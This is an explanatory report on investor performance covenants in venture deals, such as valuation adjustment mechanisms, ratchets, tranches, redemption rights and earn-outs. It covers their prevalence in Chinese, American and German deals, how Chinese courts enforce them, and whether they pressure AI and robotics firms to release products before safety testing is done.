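# Investor Performance Covenants and Their Pressure on AI Deployment Timelines

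## What performance covenants are and how they could affect safety

A performance covenant is a term in an investment contract that changes payments, price, ownership or control depending on whether a company meets a stated target. The target may be a revenue figure, a stock market listing by a certain date, a regulator's approval or a working product. If the company misses it, the investor may receive cash or extra shares, hold back the rest of the money, take seats on the board or sell its shares back. Lawyers usually use separate names for these arrangements (valuation adjustment mechanisms, ratchets, tranches, redemption rights, earn-outs), but each has a trigger, the exact event or number that activates the term, and a consequence that both sides agreed on in advance.

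Performance covenants could discourage companies that build AI systems or robots from doing safety work, meaning the testing, monitoring, staffing and delay intended to lower the chance that a product causes harm. Safety work takes money and time, and a covenant can penalize a company for spending either. A founder who will owe an investor tens of millions if a robot ships the following March instead of in December has a reason to ship in December, whether or not the robot is ready. Whether founders act on such incentives is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends a good deal on which term they signed.

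### How investors price a startup

An investor in a startup usually buys new shares, so the money goes to the company and not to the founder. Suppose a fund pays ¥100m for 10% of a robotics company. The deal values the company at ¥1bn including the new cash (the "post-money" valuation) and ¥900m without it (the "pre-money" valuation). The two sides could check a mature business's valuation against years of profits, but a startup has few or none, so they work from a forecast. If the founder expects a profit of ¥50m next year, and both sides accept that such a company is worth 20 times its annual profit, they value it at ¥1bn.

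Everything then depends on the ¥50m forecast. The founder knows the product better than anyone, may sincerely believe the forecast, and gives up less of the company if the fund believes it too. The fund knows that it has less information. Lin (2020), *Contractual Innovation in China's Venture Capital Market*, which draws on contracts, court judgments and 80 interviews, attributes the disagreement to uncertainty, unequal information and the risk that managers will spend an investor's money in their own interest. In one interview, a fund manager described a company that claimed in December 2018 to be working with a subsidiary of Didi, the ride-hailing firm, although the relationship had ended the month before. The investors learned the full story only in April. Some sought-after startups refuse to let investors inspect their books at all.

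An investor and a company can negotiate the valuation, or they can keep it and add terms that protect the investor if it proves wrong. Headline valuations are therefore a poor guide to what investors think a company is worth. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) revalued 135 American startups with reported valuations above $1bn and found that the reported figures averaged 48% above fair value. Reported valuations are calculated as if every share were worth as much as the newest ones, but most of these companies had given their latest investors major protections that older shares lacked.

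### Valuation adjustment mechanisms

A valuation adjustment mechanism (VAM) corrects the price of an investment after the investor has paid it in full. The term is common in China, where people also call the mechanism a bet-on agreement (*duidu xieyi*). If the company misses the target, the founder, another large shareholder or sometimes the company itself compensates the investor or buys back the shares. Lin lists targets including revenue and profit, new patents, product quality, launch dates and stock market listings. Early investors may care more about getting a workable product, and late investors about the listing date.

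Take the robotics company again. The fund paid ¥100m for 10% on the strength of a ¥50m profit target, and the company earns ¥30m. Lin's sample formula, which KKMP's *China Hold 'em* also sets out for Russian investors, refunds the investment in proportion to the shortfall:

cash owed = ¥100m × (1 − 30/50) = ¥40m

If the contract provides for shares instead, the founder hands over enough of them to scale up the fund's holding by the ratio of target to actual profit:

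new stake = 10% × (50/30) = 16.7%

Both results come from the same repricing. At 20 times ¥30m, the company was worth ¥600m. A 10% stake should then have cost ¥60m, hence the ¥40m refund, and ¥100m should have bought 16.7%. The fund reaches 16.7% only if the founder transfers existing shares. If the company issues new ones, the total number of shares also grows, and the fund ends up with about 15.6%.

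Under the cash formula, each ¥1m of missing profit adds ¥2m to the compensation the founder owes, because the ¥100m investment is twice the ¥50m profit target. Suppose the company could put off ¥5m of collision testing until the following year. Leaving tax aside, profit would rise from ¥30m to ¥35m and the compensation would fall from ¥40m to ¥30m, saving the founder ¥10m. Cutting ¥5m from the marketing budget would save just as much if sales held up, so a profit target gives no reason to single out safety work unless it is the easiest thing to cut.

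Real contracts can be harsher than this. One agreement in Lin's collection let the investor choose between shares and a cash payment of at least 115% of the investment, and offered the company nothing if it succeeded. Under other contracts, either side may have to pay. KKMP reports that managers of the dairy company Mengniu received 60 million shares for meeting the growth targets in their agreement with Morgan Stanley. In one structure Lin sketches, the founder owes cash or shares if a product misses its launch date. Unless the contract grades the payment by the length of the delay, the founder owes as much for a week's delay as for a year's.

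### Ratchets and tranches

A ratchet gives the investor more shares for the same money if the company misses a target. *Performance Ratchet is Enforceable in China Based on Recent Supreme Court Decision* (Tai, 2013) uses "performance ratchet" as another name for the VAM. American venture funds mostly hold convertible preferred stock. Its holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes, and they can exchange their shares for ordinary ones at a set conversion price. The ratchet familiar to American investors adjusts this price.

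Suppose a fund invests $50m that can convert into ordinary shares at $10 each, giving it 5m shares. If revenue falls below the agreed figure, a revenue ratchet lowers the conversion price to $8 and the fund gets 6.25m shares instead, with no payment by either side. If the company had 50m shares in all, counting the fund's original 5m, the fund's stake rises from 10% to 12.2% and every other holder's stake shrinks slightly. A founder's 40% stake, for example, falls to 39%. This is milder than the VAM above, where the founder alone gives up 6.7 percentage points.

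Investors also use "ratchet" for a clause that cuts the conversion price when the company later sells shares more cheaply to someone else. Missing a revenue target does not trigger this clause without such a sale. Lin treats this as the main difference between American conversion terms and Chinese VAMs, which take effect on poor performance alone.

With tranches, the investor pays a promised investment in instalments and holds some of the money back until the company reaches a milestone. *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives the example of a $10m round in which the investor pays $5m at once and the other $5m when the company reaches $10m in annual recurring revenue or wins approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The National Venture Capital Association, the American industry's trade body, had just added such terms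 to its model contracts (NVCA, 2025).

Milestones often fall when the business plan calls for more cash, so a company that misses one may run short of money within weeks. Foley & Lardner mention the launch of a "version 2.0" product as a possible milestone and ask who decides whether the company has reached it. If the contract defines the launch loosely, the company might meet the milestone just by releasing the product. Mondaq lists several remedies for a near miss: partial funding, extensions, renegotiation and, in deals kinder to founders, a 60-day grace period. A 60-day delay matters little to most investors but could give the company enough time to finish a round of tests.

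The same logic extends to staff pay and to control of the company. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 American venture investments. In one, employees' shares vested (became theirs to keep) when the company released a second major version of the product with significant new functions. In another, the investors took voting control if operating profit fell below a threshold. Any time limit on such conditions was typically 12 to 18 months from closing. Some investors dislike milestones because that is a short time for a company that may not yet know what it is selling. AVC's *Milestone Based Investing*, a venture capitalist's blog post, warns that the entrepreneur "ends up targeting the wrong things just to get the money".

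### Redemption rights and earn-outs

A stake in an unlisted company is hard to sell, so some investors negotiate a redemption right, which lets them sell the shares back, usually if the company has not listed by a set date. Liang and Gong, in *Understanding the valuation adjustment mechanism*, describe the price as the original investment plus a fixed return. At 10% compound interest, an investor who put in ¥100m with a four-year deadline could claim ¥100m × 1.1⁴, or about ¥146m.

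Who owes that sum varies by country. When a mainland Chinese company raises money, its founders are customarily liable for the buyback along with the company, according to *Looking Beyond Silicon Valley* (2025), a comparison of nine markets by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The investor can then pursue the founder for the whole amount. The American model contract includes redemption only as an option, which investors rarely obtain, and sets the price at the original price or fair market value, whichever is greater, with no mention of a fixed return. Lin distinguishes redemption rights, which are meant to preserve an exit, from VAMs, which are meant to compensate for a missed target. The two overlap in practice because many Chinese VAMs use a buyback as the compensation.

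A listing deadline affects product releases only indirectly. The founder needs a company that a stock exchange and its investors will accept. Shipped products and growing sales help with that, but a serious accident a month before the listing would hurt the company's chances. Chinese regulators have at times suspended all new listings, and in those periods nothing a founder did would have made a difference.

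An earn-out is a takeover term under which the buyer pays part of the price later, if the acquired business meets milestones. Business Law Today's *The Ins and Outs of Earn-Outs* (2022) quotes a Delaware ruling that such a clause often turns "today's disagreement over price into tomorrow's litigation over the outcome". The sellers bear the risk while the buyer usually runs the business, which causes conflict, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts* (2026) explains. If the sellers stay in charge, the buyer may instead accuse them of chasing short-term numbers at the expense of long-term value.

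A dispute over a video game shows how strongly such a clause can affect a release date. In 2021 the South Korean company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds for $500m plus an earn-out of up to $250m. According to the judgment that Kotaku quotes, Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8m. Revenue of $100m would have produced a payment of about $94m, and the payment would have reached its cap at revenue near $150m. Between $69.8m and that point, every extra dollar of sales cost Krafton more than it brought in. The sellers therefore had a financial reason to release the studio's next game, *Subnautica 2*, before the earn-out period closed, while Krafton had one to delay it.

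The studio's leaders had kept control over launch decisions. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, internal projections showed that the game "would easily trigger the earnout". Krafton then dismissed three of the leaders. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) report that the only reason it gave was their intention to go ahead with a "premature release". The court found that this reason was a pretext, restored the chief executive's authority and extended the earn-out period, according to Nossaman's *Delaware Courts Sharpen Focus on Earn Outs* (2026). Although a video game poses no safety risk, the case is a reason to treat evidence from more dangerous industries with care, because an accusation that someone wanted to release too early can be a tactic in a dispute over a milestone payment.

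### Covenants and ordinary investor pressure

A founder who has signed none of these terms still has to satisfy investors, because someone must agree to put in more money before the company's cash runs out. Kaplan and Stromberg explain in a footnote that a new financing round differs from a tranche because its price and terms have not been set in advance. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) uses the same distinction to sort 464 financing rounds in 290 German companies into pure milestone financing, pure round financing and mixtures of the two.

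It is not obvious whether a tranche or the need to raise a future round puts more pressure on a release date. A founder with a tranche knows what to deliver, while a founder who needs a future round has to guess what the next investor will want to see, and a launched product is a natural guess. A company with $5m waiting on the result of a safety test may be under less pressure to launch than one that must impress new investors by the summer. The blog post from AVC recommends smaller and more frequent rounds in place of milestones, which would remove the covenant but expose founders to ordinary fundraising pressure more often. The two arrangements can also be combined, as in one of Lin's sample VAMs, which makes the founder compensate the investor if the next round values the company below a target.

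When a company under a covenant releases a product early, the covenant may have played no part. Checking this requires a comparison with a similar company that is equally short of cash but has no covenant, and such comparisons are hard to find. Investors also have most reason to demand covenants from companies whose forecasts they distrust, and those companies might cut corners anyway. But a covenant's influence is easier to look for than that of ordinary pressure, because it sets a known date or number and a known loss for missing it. Often the person who would bear that loss is also known.

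### Four questions about any covenant

Whether a particular covenant threatens safety work depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Would early release help the company meet the trigger?
2. Is the target close enough to change anyone's behaviour?
3. Who loses what if the company misses it?
4. Can the company cut safety work without the investor or a regulator noticing?

Releasing a product early plainly helps a company meet a launch date, and it helps meet a revenue target if the sales arrive before the measuring period ends. The effect on a profit target is less clear. Many technology startups lose more money in the short term as they gain customers, as Lin points out, so a profit target could delay a launch while also reducing the testing budget. If the milestone is a regulator's approval, releasing early doesn't help, because the company has to finish the required tests to get paid.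 Some triggers penalise a bad release. In one contract that Kaplan and Stromberg describe, the founder received options once enough customers had bought the product and given positive feedback.

Distance from the target matters most when the consequence is all or nothing. Skipping two weeks of tests may greatly benefit a founder who is ten days behind a launch date, but it does nothing for one who is six months behind. With a sliding scale, the incentive applies across a range of results. Under the cash formula above, each extra ¥1m of profit saves the founder ¥2m until profit reaches ¥50m. In the Krafton earn-out, the incentive applied between $69.8m and roughly $150m of revenue. Targets are often out of reach from the start, because strong investors push for high ones and confident founders may volunteer them. Lin blames this for the high number of failures. Under all-or-nothing terms,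 it could also leave many covenants with little effect on behaviour by the time the deadline comes.

Who bears the loss from a missed target depends on the covenant. A VAM or a Chinese buyback clause can reach the founder's own property, while a ratchet spreads a smaller loss over all the other shareholders. An unpaid tranche hurts the whole company, including the safety staff whose salaries it would have covered. In an earn-out, the sellers forgo a gain but owe nothing. The person who decides on the release may not be the one who bears the loss, and a founder whose only asset is a stake in the company has little else for an investor to take. Whoever decides has to weigh these losses against the harm from an accident, which is uncertain, comes later and falls partly on people outside the company.

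Economists have long argued that when a contract rewards one task among several, people shift their effort towards the rewarded one. How far they can shift it depends on what outsiders can see. Under a valuation adjustment mechanism (VAM), the company holds the data, and investors often have no independent way to check it. Some Chinese companies have paid people to buy their products to look popular, a practice known as *shuadan*. Skipping a test that no outsider knew about is easier than faking sales, though it is harder where a regulator must review the test results before the product can be sold. An investor who notices may still say nothing, since an early launch that worries the engineers could raise the value of the investor's shares. But investors can also write the test into the contract. Kaplan and Stromberg found contracts under which investors would release committed money only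 when new clinical tests were complete, so a company that skipped the tests would lose that funding.

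## How common the terms are in American and Chinese deals

Chinese investors use performance covenants much more often than American investors do, except perhaps in the life sciences. The difference is hard to measure because most investment contracts are private. Researchers have collected contracts from law firms, reconstructed them from lawsuits or read them in a bank's files. Some law firms also publish counts of the deals they handled. None of these counts separates out AI companies.

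### Chinese contracts and court judgments

Lin looked for VAMs in two sets of documents. One set is 40 investment agreements from 2017 to 2019, which came from Chinese law firms and venture funds. Lin gives the number with a VAM as 28 (70%) in the main text but 20 (50%) in a footnote. The set is not a random sample and excludes deals with foreign parties, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole market.

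The other set consists of 253 court judgments from November 2012 to October 2019. They can't show how common VAMs are, because Lin selected only cases that involved one, but they give a better idea of which targets the parties agreed to. Lin's categories add up to about 162 cases (64%) with a listing target, either on a main stock exchange or on the National Equities Exchange and Quotations, a market for smaller companies' shares. About 120 (47%) involved profit or another financial target, and about 50 involved both.

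Only about 35 cases had any other kind of condition. A VAM can depend on a launch date, but none of the examples Lin gives from these cases involves one. Launch-date terms may be rare, or the parties may settle before anyone sues. Some disputes may also go to arbitration, where results are confidential in China.

Two of the less common conditions still matter for safety work. Some VAMs took effect if the company failed to obtain a licence it needed, which penalises a founder for ignoring a regulator. Others took effect if the company seriously departed from a business plan its board or shareholders had adopted. If the plan promised a robot by December, a long delay for testing might count as such a departure.

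In about 195 of the 253 cases (77%), the investor could demand a buyback. Cash compensation was available in 73 and extra shares in only 22. Among the 40 agreements, cash was the most common remedy, appearing in 15. Buybacks may be more common in the lawsuits because a buyback claim covers the whole investment and is more likely to be worth the cost of suing. Chinese courts have sometimes refused to enforce VAMs against the company itself, which gives investors a reason to seek compensation from the founder or another large shareholder.

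### Why VAMs spread in China

Lin suggests the primary reason may be a lack of information about startups and the risk that managers will misuse investors' money, both of which are worse in China. But every venture market has these problems to some degree, so Lin also points to Chinese law, which denied investors the alternatives. An American fund that distrusts a forecast can buy convertible preferred stock, but ordinary Chinese startups could not issue it. A pilot scheme from 2013 allowed preferred stock only for some listed and other public companies, and generally without the right to convert. Convertible bonds were hardly an option either. By 2018, only six companies had issued them privately, raising ¥340m in total.

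Investors could write a priority claim on the company's assets into the contract but could not be sure of enforcing it. Chinese company law divides a failed company's remaining assets in proportion to shareholdings, and scholars disagree about whether a contract can change that. Some local registrars rejected company articles that departed from their standard form. A side agreement with the founder avoided much of this trouble. Lin adds that minority shareholders had few legal remedies.

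The earliest Chinese VAMs Lin found involved American investors, including Morgan Stanley, which invested in Mengniu in 2003, and Goldman Sachs, which invested in the meat producer Yurun in 2005. Lin could not establish whether Americans had invented the VAM for Chinese deals. Its use doesn't seem to have spread from China to the United States. Practitioners from the United States, Britain and Singapore told Lin that they had never used a VAM, and a search of two large legal databases found no American or Commonwealth cases on the subject. An Indian lawyer did describe a similar term, an option to sell the shares back at an agreed price if the company misses a performance target.

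If the legal obstacles were decisive, American AI companies are unlikely to sign VAMs unless their investors lose access to preferred stock. For Chinese AI companies, the holding company's location matters. Morrison Foerster links the custom of making founders liable for buybacks to holding companies in mainland China, but many Chinese startups raise money through a holding company abroad, often in the Cayman Islands.

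More recent figures come from the law firm Zhong Lun, which wrote the China chapter of Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). The firm says that over 90% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include redemption rights, and that founders are personally liable in about two thirds of those. Together, these figures imply that founders are personally liable in roughly 60% of all deals. Elsewhere in the chapter, the firm puts founder liability at over 90% of redemption "cases", by which it may mean disputes. Zhong Lun describes no sample or period, so the figures are best read as an experienced firm's impression of the market.

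They also cover more than missed revenue or launch targets. Zhong Lun lists failing to go public, missing a valuation and falling short of financial benchmarks as typical triggers, but doesn't give the share of each. The 90% therefore includes founders with a listing deadline four years away as well as those with a profit target due in December.

### Milestone payments in Germany and the United States

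The most representative contract sample comes from Germany. Bienz and Hirsch drew it at random from the files of KfW, a development bank that supported venture funds and received the paperwork for their deals. It covers 464 financing rounds from 1991 to 2004. Bienz and Hirsch counted a round as milestone financing if at least 20% of the money depended on milestones fixed in the contract, such as revenue, patents or a prototype.

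In the sample, 70% of deals paid the money in stages. Most of these left later funding to a new negotiation, but 41% of the staged deals used milestones, alone or alongside later rounds. Milestones appeared in about 29% of all deals. Life-science companies made up a fifth of the sample, so even if all their deals had milestones, at least about a quarter of the milestone deals must have come from other industries.

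The share also changed with the market. Among staged deals, 14% had milestones before 1998 and 53% had them after 2000, when the technology boom had ended. Bienz and Hirsch argue that the parties set milestones in advance when they expect the founder to be in a weak bargaining position by the time the company needs more money. Milestones protect such a founder because an investor who has promised to pay can't use the company's lack of cash to force a lower price. By this reasoning, sought-after AI companies should have few milestones during a boom and more after a downturn.

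Kaplan and Stromberg's study of 213 investments gives the closest view of actual American contracts. It found that investors' financial, voting and board rights frequently depended on measures of financial and non-financial performance, though most of the contracts date from the 1990s. *Venture Capital Contracts* (2022), by Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg, uses a much larger set of first financing rounds, but it concentrates on terms that don't depend on the company meeting a target: the investor's share of the company, participation rights (a claim to extra proceeds when the company is sold), board seats and pay-to-play clauses, which penalise investors who don't join later rounds.

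Current American figures come mainly from Cooley, a law firm that represents many startups. Cooley's *$39.9B Invested Across 165 Deals; Median Pre-Money Valuations Trend Upward* (2026) reports that 28.1% of the firm's life-science financings in the first quarter of 2026 (9 of 32) had tranches. Its *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) puts the third-quarter share at 31.7% (13 of 41). Cooley suggests that the market may be becoming more "milestone-driven".

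There are too few deals to show that, because in a quarter with 25 deals a single contract moves the share by four percentage points. Cooley's *Pay-to-Play Remains High at 10.1%* (2025) gives the same 31.7% for the second quarter of 2025, and Cooley's *Up and Flat Rounds Increased; Recapitalization, Pay to Play and Redemption Decreased* (2026) gives 23.6% by the end of that year. Over the six quarters to September 2026, about 74 of roughly 260 deals (28%) had tranches. Some of those tranches may depend on a date rather than a milestone, since Cooley counts only whether a deal has tranches.

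Cooley publishes no tranche figure for technology companies, although AI-related deals made up 41% of its financings in the third quarter of 2026. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner report anecdotally that tranches are moving from later-stage life sciences into earlier-stage technology deals, especially where regulation or finding customers is a large risk. *Milestone Money* (Kapen, 2025) also describes more investors in software and consumer startups insisting on milestones, but gives no count. No current figure for software or AI deals seems to exist, and the published evidence would be about as consistent with a share of 2% as with 15%.

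Redemption rights are easier to compare across the two countries. They appeared in one of Cooley's 162 deals (0.6%) in the third quarter of 2026 and in 4.8% the quarter before, compared with Zhong Lun's figure of "over 90%". Cooley represents startups and Zhong Lun gives no sample, but the gap is too wide to be explained by how the two firms count.

### Who decides that a company has met a milestone

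In October 2025, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) added tranche terms to its model contracts, partly reviving an older clause. Its 2007 model *Stock Purchase Agreement* had an optional clause for "Milestone Shares", which investors had to buy once either the board or the investors certified that certain events had happened. A later revision deleted the clause, and by 2020 a footnote in NVCA's *Stock Purchase Agreement* (2020) only distinguished tranches from a rolling close, in which further investors join a round on the same terms. A summary on JD Supra describes milestone closings as most common in life-science deals. The clause's return probably reflects wider demand, but it is weak evidence of how many deals use it.

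Suppose a robotics company raises $10m under the new terms. The investors pay $5m at the first closing and commit to paying the rest when the company has placed 100 robots with paying customers. An annex to the contract defines this milestone. Once the company believes it has met the milestone, someone has to certify this, and the investors then pay the second $5m at a further closing. If an investor fails to pay, an optional clause converts its preferred shares into ordinary ones, so it loses its priority over other shareholders.

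At the second closing, the company may also have to repeat the assurances it gave at the first. Kapen warns that repeating all of them gives investors more chances to back out, and recommends limiting them to basics such as ownership of the technology. But the longer list has a safety advantage. It usually covers lawsuits and compliance with the law, so a serious accident between the closings could cost the company its second payment even if all 100 robots were in place.

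The model terms let the parties choose who certifies the result. Investors often want the right to approve it themselves, while founders fear that an investor who has changed its mind will find fault with it. According to Kapen, the association suggests certification by the board or validation by a third party. A board that the founders control might accept 100 unfinished robots that need constant human help, while an outside engineer with a written test would be harder to satisfy. But a third party checks only what the contract requires, and "placed with paying customers" includes no safety requirement.

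In *Milestones and money*, Ng, the legal lead of a Singaporean life-science investor, explains that investors can waive a missed milestone and release the next tranche, but advises founders not to plan on it. Investors who have already paid $5m have a reason to be flexible, since refusing the rest could destroy the value of their stake. A founder who needs two more months for collision tests may therefore be in less danger than the contract implies. But the founder can't know in advance whether the investors will agree, and asking for a waiver gives them an opportunity to ask for a lower price.

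The amount at stake depends on how the parties split the round. In Ng's example of a S$9m investment in three equal parts, S$6m depends on milestones. If the payments start at S$1.5m and rise to S$4.5m, the company starts work with only a sixth of the money. Ng considers the opposite arrangement, with most of the cash up front, less common.

### Revenue ratchets in American venture deals

How common ratchets are in the United States depends on what triggers them. Accounts of startup finance sometimes describe them as common, but the evidence does not support this for ratchets tied to revenue. Lin found no equivalent of the VAM in the association's model documents, Cooley's standard forms or the law firm Fenwick & West's surveys of Silicon Valley deals, and none of Cooley's recent reports gives a figure for revenue ratchets. Some individual contracts do include revenue ratchets, and Kapen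 mentions a close substitute, a later tranche whose price changes with the company's performance. How many American deals include either term is unknown, but a term that the standard forms and surveys leave out is unlikely to be common.

Price protection in later rounds is certainly common, but mostly in a mild form. Suppose an investor can convert its shares at $10 each, the company has 50m shares, and it then sells 10m new ones at $8. A full ratchet cuts the investor's conversion price to $8. The usual American formula, the broad-based weighted average, takes account of how many cheap shares the company sold:

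new price = $10 × (50m + 8m) / (50m + 10m) = $9.67

The 8m in the formula is the number of shares the new investment would have bought at the old price. An investor with 5m shares would end up with 6.25m under the full ratchet and 5.17m under the weighted average. If the company sold only 100,000 shares at $8, the full ratchet would still cut the price to $8, while the weighted average would barely lower it. Morrison Foerster describe the weighted average as by far the standard approach in the United States outside special situations, and report seeing full ratchets in some German deals. Neither adjustment takes effect unless the company sells shares at a lower price, which happened in 7.7% of Cooley's deals in the third quarter of 2026. That figure excludes companies that couldn't raise money at any price.

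Ratchets on the listing price give investors extra shares if the company goes public below an agreed price. Gornall and Strebulaev found that roughly one in seven of the 135 highly valued startups they studied had guaranteed their latest investors a return at listing. These companies are closer in size to the large AI developers than a typical startup is. The guarantee concerns the share price, so a founder who expects a poor price has a reason to postpone the listing. The guarantee could also encourage the company to release a product that impresses the stock market, though a product that fails in public would make the guarantee more expensive.

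Conversion terms of this kind appear in an American company's charter, which is public, so researchers can study them without the company's help. Tranche conditions are usually in the purchase agreement, which stays private. This may be why academics have published figures on listing guarantees but not on milestones in AI deals.

### Which triggers reward early release

The table sets what is known about the use of each trigger beside the effect that an early release would have on it.

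| What the trigger measures | Evidence of its use | Would early release help to meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Part of the financial targets in about 47% of Lin's judgments | Only if early sales bring in more than the launch costs |
| Revenue | Part of the same 47%; an example of an American tranche in Foley & Lardner; no separate count | Yes, if the sales count before the period ends |
| Listing date | About 64% of Lin's judgments | Indirectly, by making the company easier to list |
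| Technical result | Typical of drug companies' tranches, according to Ng; no separate count | Usually not, unless a public demonstration is enough |
| Product launch | Examples in Lin and Foley & Lardner; no count | Yes, directly |

The best-documented trigger is the listing date, which is only loosely tied to when a product ships. Launch dates are the most closely tied, but there is no count of how many deals use them as triggers. The Chinese figures therefore show that many founders are under contractual pressure, but give much less evidence about whether that pressure is to release something early.

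Technical results are the hardest to classify because so much depends on the wording. Ng advises drug companies to replace "good preclinical progress" with a specific event, such as applying to begin human trials and passing the regulator's review without a clinical hold (an order that stops a trial, usually over safety concerns). Under that wording, a founder who rushed the safety work might not get the money. Most AI software has no comparable review before release, so the investor and company would have to write their own test into the contract and agree on who runs it.

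Ng also observes that milestones become more commercial as a company gets closer to its customers. A drug company may be years from its first sale, while a software company can have customers within months. If tranches become common in AI deals, more of them will probably depend on revenue than in biotech, so the life-science figures would understate how often AI tranches reward early release.

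## What Chinese courts do when a target is missed

Chinese courts enforce VAMs and redemption rights, mostly against founders and other shareholders, and investors usually win. Investors seldom collect much of the money, but a founder can still lose a great deal, so founders have a reason to hurry to meet their targets.

### The Haifu case and the 2019 guidance

In 2007 an investment firm called Haifu paid ¥20m for 3.85% of Shiheng, a metals company in Gansu province. A Hong Kong company, Wisdom Asia, owned the rest. If Shiheng's profit for 2008 fell below ¥30m, Haifu could claim back its money in proportion to the shortfall, from Shiheng first and from Wisdom Asia if Shiheng did not pay. Shiheng earned ¥26,858, according to Clifford Chance's *Chinese Courts Rule on Value Adjustment Mechanism* (2013), so the sum due was almost the whole investment:

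¥20m × (1 − 26,858/30,000,000) = ¥19,982,095

The trial court dismissed Haifu's claim, holding that the promise broke the rule that shareholders divide profits in proportion to their holdings, and that it harmed Shiheng and its creditors. The appeal court treated most of the ¥20m as an illegal loan, because Haifu had bought a guaranteed profit and had no licence to lend. It ordered Shiheng and Wisdom Asia to return that part with interest. In November 2012 the Supreme People's Court held that the promise did not bind Shiheng, because its creditors would suffer, but did bind Wisdom Asia, because a payment from one shareholder to another took nothing from the company. It ordered Wisdom Asia to pay the full ¥19,982,095.

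Clifford Chance advised investors to write future VAMs as agreements between shareholders, which in a startup usually means an agreement with the founder.

In November 2019, the Supreme People's Court changed its position on VAMs made with the company itself, which judges now treat as valid in principle. The change came in the *全国法院民商事审判工作会议纪要* (2019), the minutes of a national conference on civil and commercial trials, which judges may use in their reasoning but can't cite as the legal basis of a judgment. Investors may still struggle to get paid, because the company must formally reduce its capital before it can buy back shares. Kailiang Ma, a law scholar writing for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, in 2026, explains that this means notifying creditors, typically over 45 days, and winning a shareholder vote that now often has to be unanimous. Founders are least willing to cooperate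 when the company is struggling, which is when investors want their money back. *Study on Legal Issues in the Implementation of Valuation Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) criticises the minutes for subjecting cash compensation to the procedure for distributing profits, since a company that has missed a profit target may have none to distribute.

A claim against a founder faces neither hurdle, and the effect is visible in judgments by Beijing courts from 2020 to 2024. *汉坤股权回购纠纷实务指引（第二版）* (Liu, Liu and Huang, 2025), a guide to buyback disputes by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, reports that founders alone owed the buyback in 65% of the cases examined, founders and the company together in 25%, and the company alone in 10%. The lawyers use "founder" for anyone other than the company who promised to buy the shares, so the combined 90% includes some corporate shareholders like Wisdom Asia.

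### Six months to demand a buyback

A missed deadline does not trigger a buyback unless the investor asks for one. In August 2024, a judge of the Supreme People's Court answered a Shanghai judge's question about how long the investor can wait to ask. Global Law Office (2024) describes the question as long controversial. According to the summary by Zhang and Liu (2024) in *焦点热议：回购权行权期限的答疑意见解读*, the investor must ask within any period the contract sets. If the contract sets none, the investor must ask within a reasonable time, which should not exceed six months. An investor who asks in time then has the usual three years to sue for payment.

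A founder who hears nothing for six months may therefore be free of the debt. But the answer also penalises patient investors. Wang and Cai, in *最高院股权回购行权期限答疑意见解读与应对*, observe that investors often prefer to look for a buyer for their shares or give managers time to improve results, both of which take far longer than six months. They warn of a rush of demands. An investor who would once have given a robotics company another year to finish its tests now has a reason to send the demand first and negotiate afterwards.

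The answer is guidance for the courts' internal use, and its early effect on rulings seems to have been small. By mid-2025, Zhong Lun (2025) had found only one published case in which a court relied on it. In three arbitration awards that came before the Shanghai Financial Court, the arbitrators did not accept that an investor loses the right after six months. The Supreme People's Court dropped the six-month limit in September 2025, when it published a draft interpretation of company law. Gu, He and colleagues (2025), in *权利之界，行权之限*, explain that under the draft, if the contract sets no period, the investor would have a "reasonable" time to decide, starting only once the shareholder who owes the buyback asks for a decision.

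### Claims after listings slowed

Investors rarely used redemption rights before the pandemic. Fund executives told the *Financial Times* (Olcott, 2024) that successes had always made up for failures. Then listings became scarce. *Private Equity 2025* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the money raised in mainland listings fell to ¥67.35bn in 2024. Funds came under pressure to return cash to their own backers.

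Reuters' *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights* (2024) cites data from the consultancy Zero2IPO showing that exits through redemption nearly tripled to 641 in 2023, then rose 68% year on year in the first nine months of 2024. Han Kun's lawyers report a smaller rise in 2023, from 475 to 604, then a jump to 1,031 in 2024. In 2025, redemptions made up 25.3% of 5,211 exits, or about 1,320, according to Zero2IPO data cited in *万亿创投基金到期大考，如何化解对赌困局？* (Cao, 2026). Its author, Cao Huitao, chairs the investment group Xike Holdings and opposes the way funds now use VAMs.

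The most widely quoted number is much larger. Reuters reported an estimate by the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners that about 14,000 startups were at risk of redemption claims, over investments worth as much as ¥8.6tn. Caixin Global's *China's Languishing IPO Market Strains Startup-Investor Relations* (2024) had earlier described Lifeng's figure as 130,000 investments, in about 14,000 companies, that funds would have trouble exiting. Han Kun's lawyers count 12,327 investments worth ¥1.42tn in 2021, the busiest year between 2020 and 2024. At that pace, investors would need more than ten years to make 130,000 investments and about six to spend ¥8.6tn, so Lifeng seems to have counted a large share of the companies venture funds still held. Its estimate is best read as the number of founders who could face a claim if listings stayed scarce, not the number of actual disputes.

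Yue (2024), in *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market*, counted 41 litigation tenders that Shenzhen Capital Group, a leading state-backed fund, had issued since the start of 2023. Of these, 35 concerned buybacks. Most followed a missed listing date. Olcott, citing Caixin, reported the tenders as 41 lawsuits, but a tender doesn't prove that a suit followed.

### How often investors win, and what they collect

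Han Kun's lawyers found 1,089 published court decisions on buybacks from 2020 to 2024. Investors won all or part of their claim in 84.5% of the first-instance cases and lost completely in 12.5%. On appeal, courts left 73.4% of judgments unchanged. The lawyers point out that defendants have little to argue about when the target is a listing deadline, since anyone can check whether the company has listed.

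The yearly number of decisions fell from 374 to 89 over the period, while buybacks became more common. The lawyers suggest this is because courts published fewer judgments and more investors chose confidential arbitration. Shenzhen's arbitration court handled 8,700 investment and financing disputes of all kinds in 2024, about twice as many as in 2022. The win rate is therefore based on a shrinking and possibly unrepresentative share of disputes.

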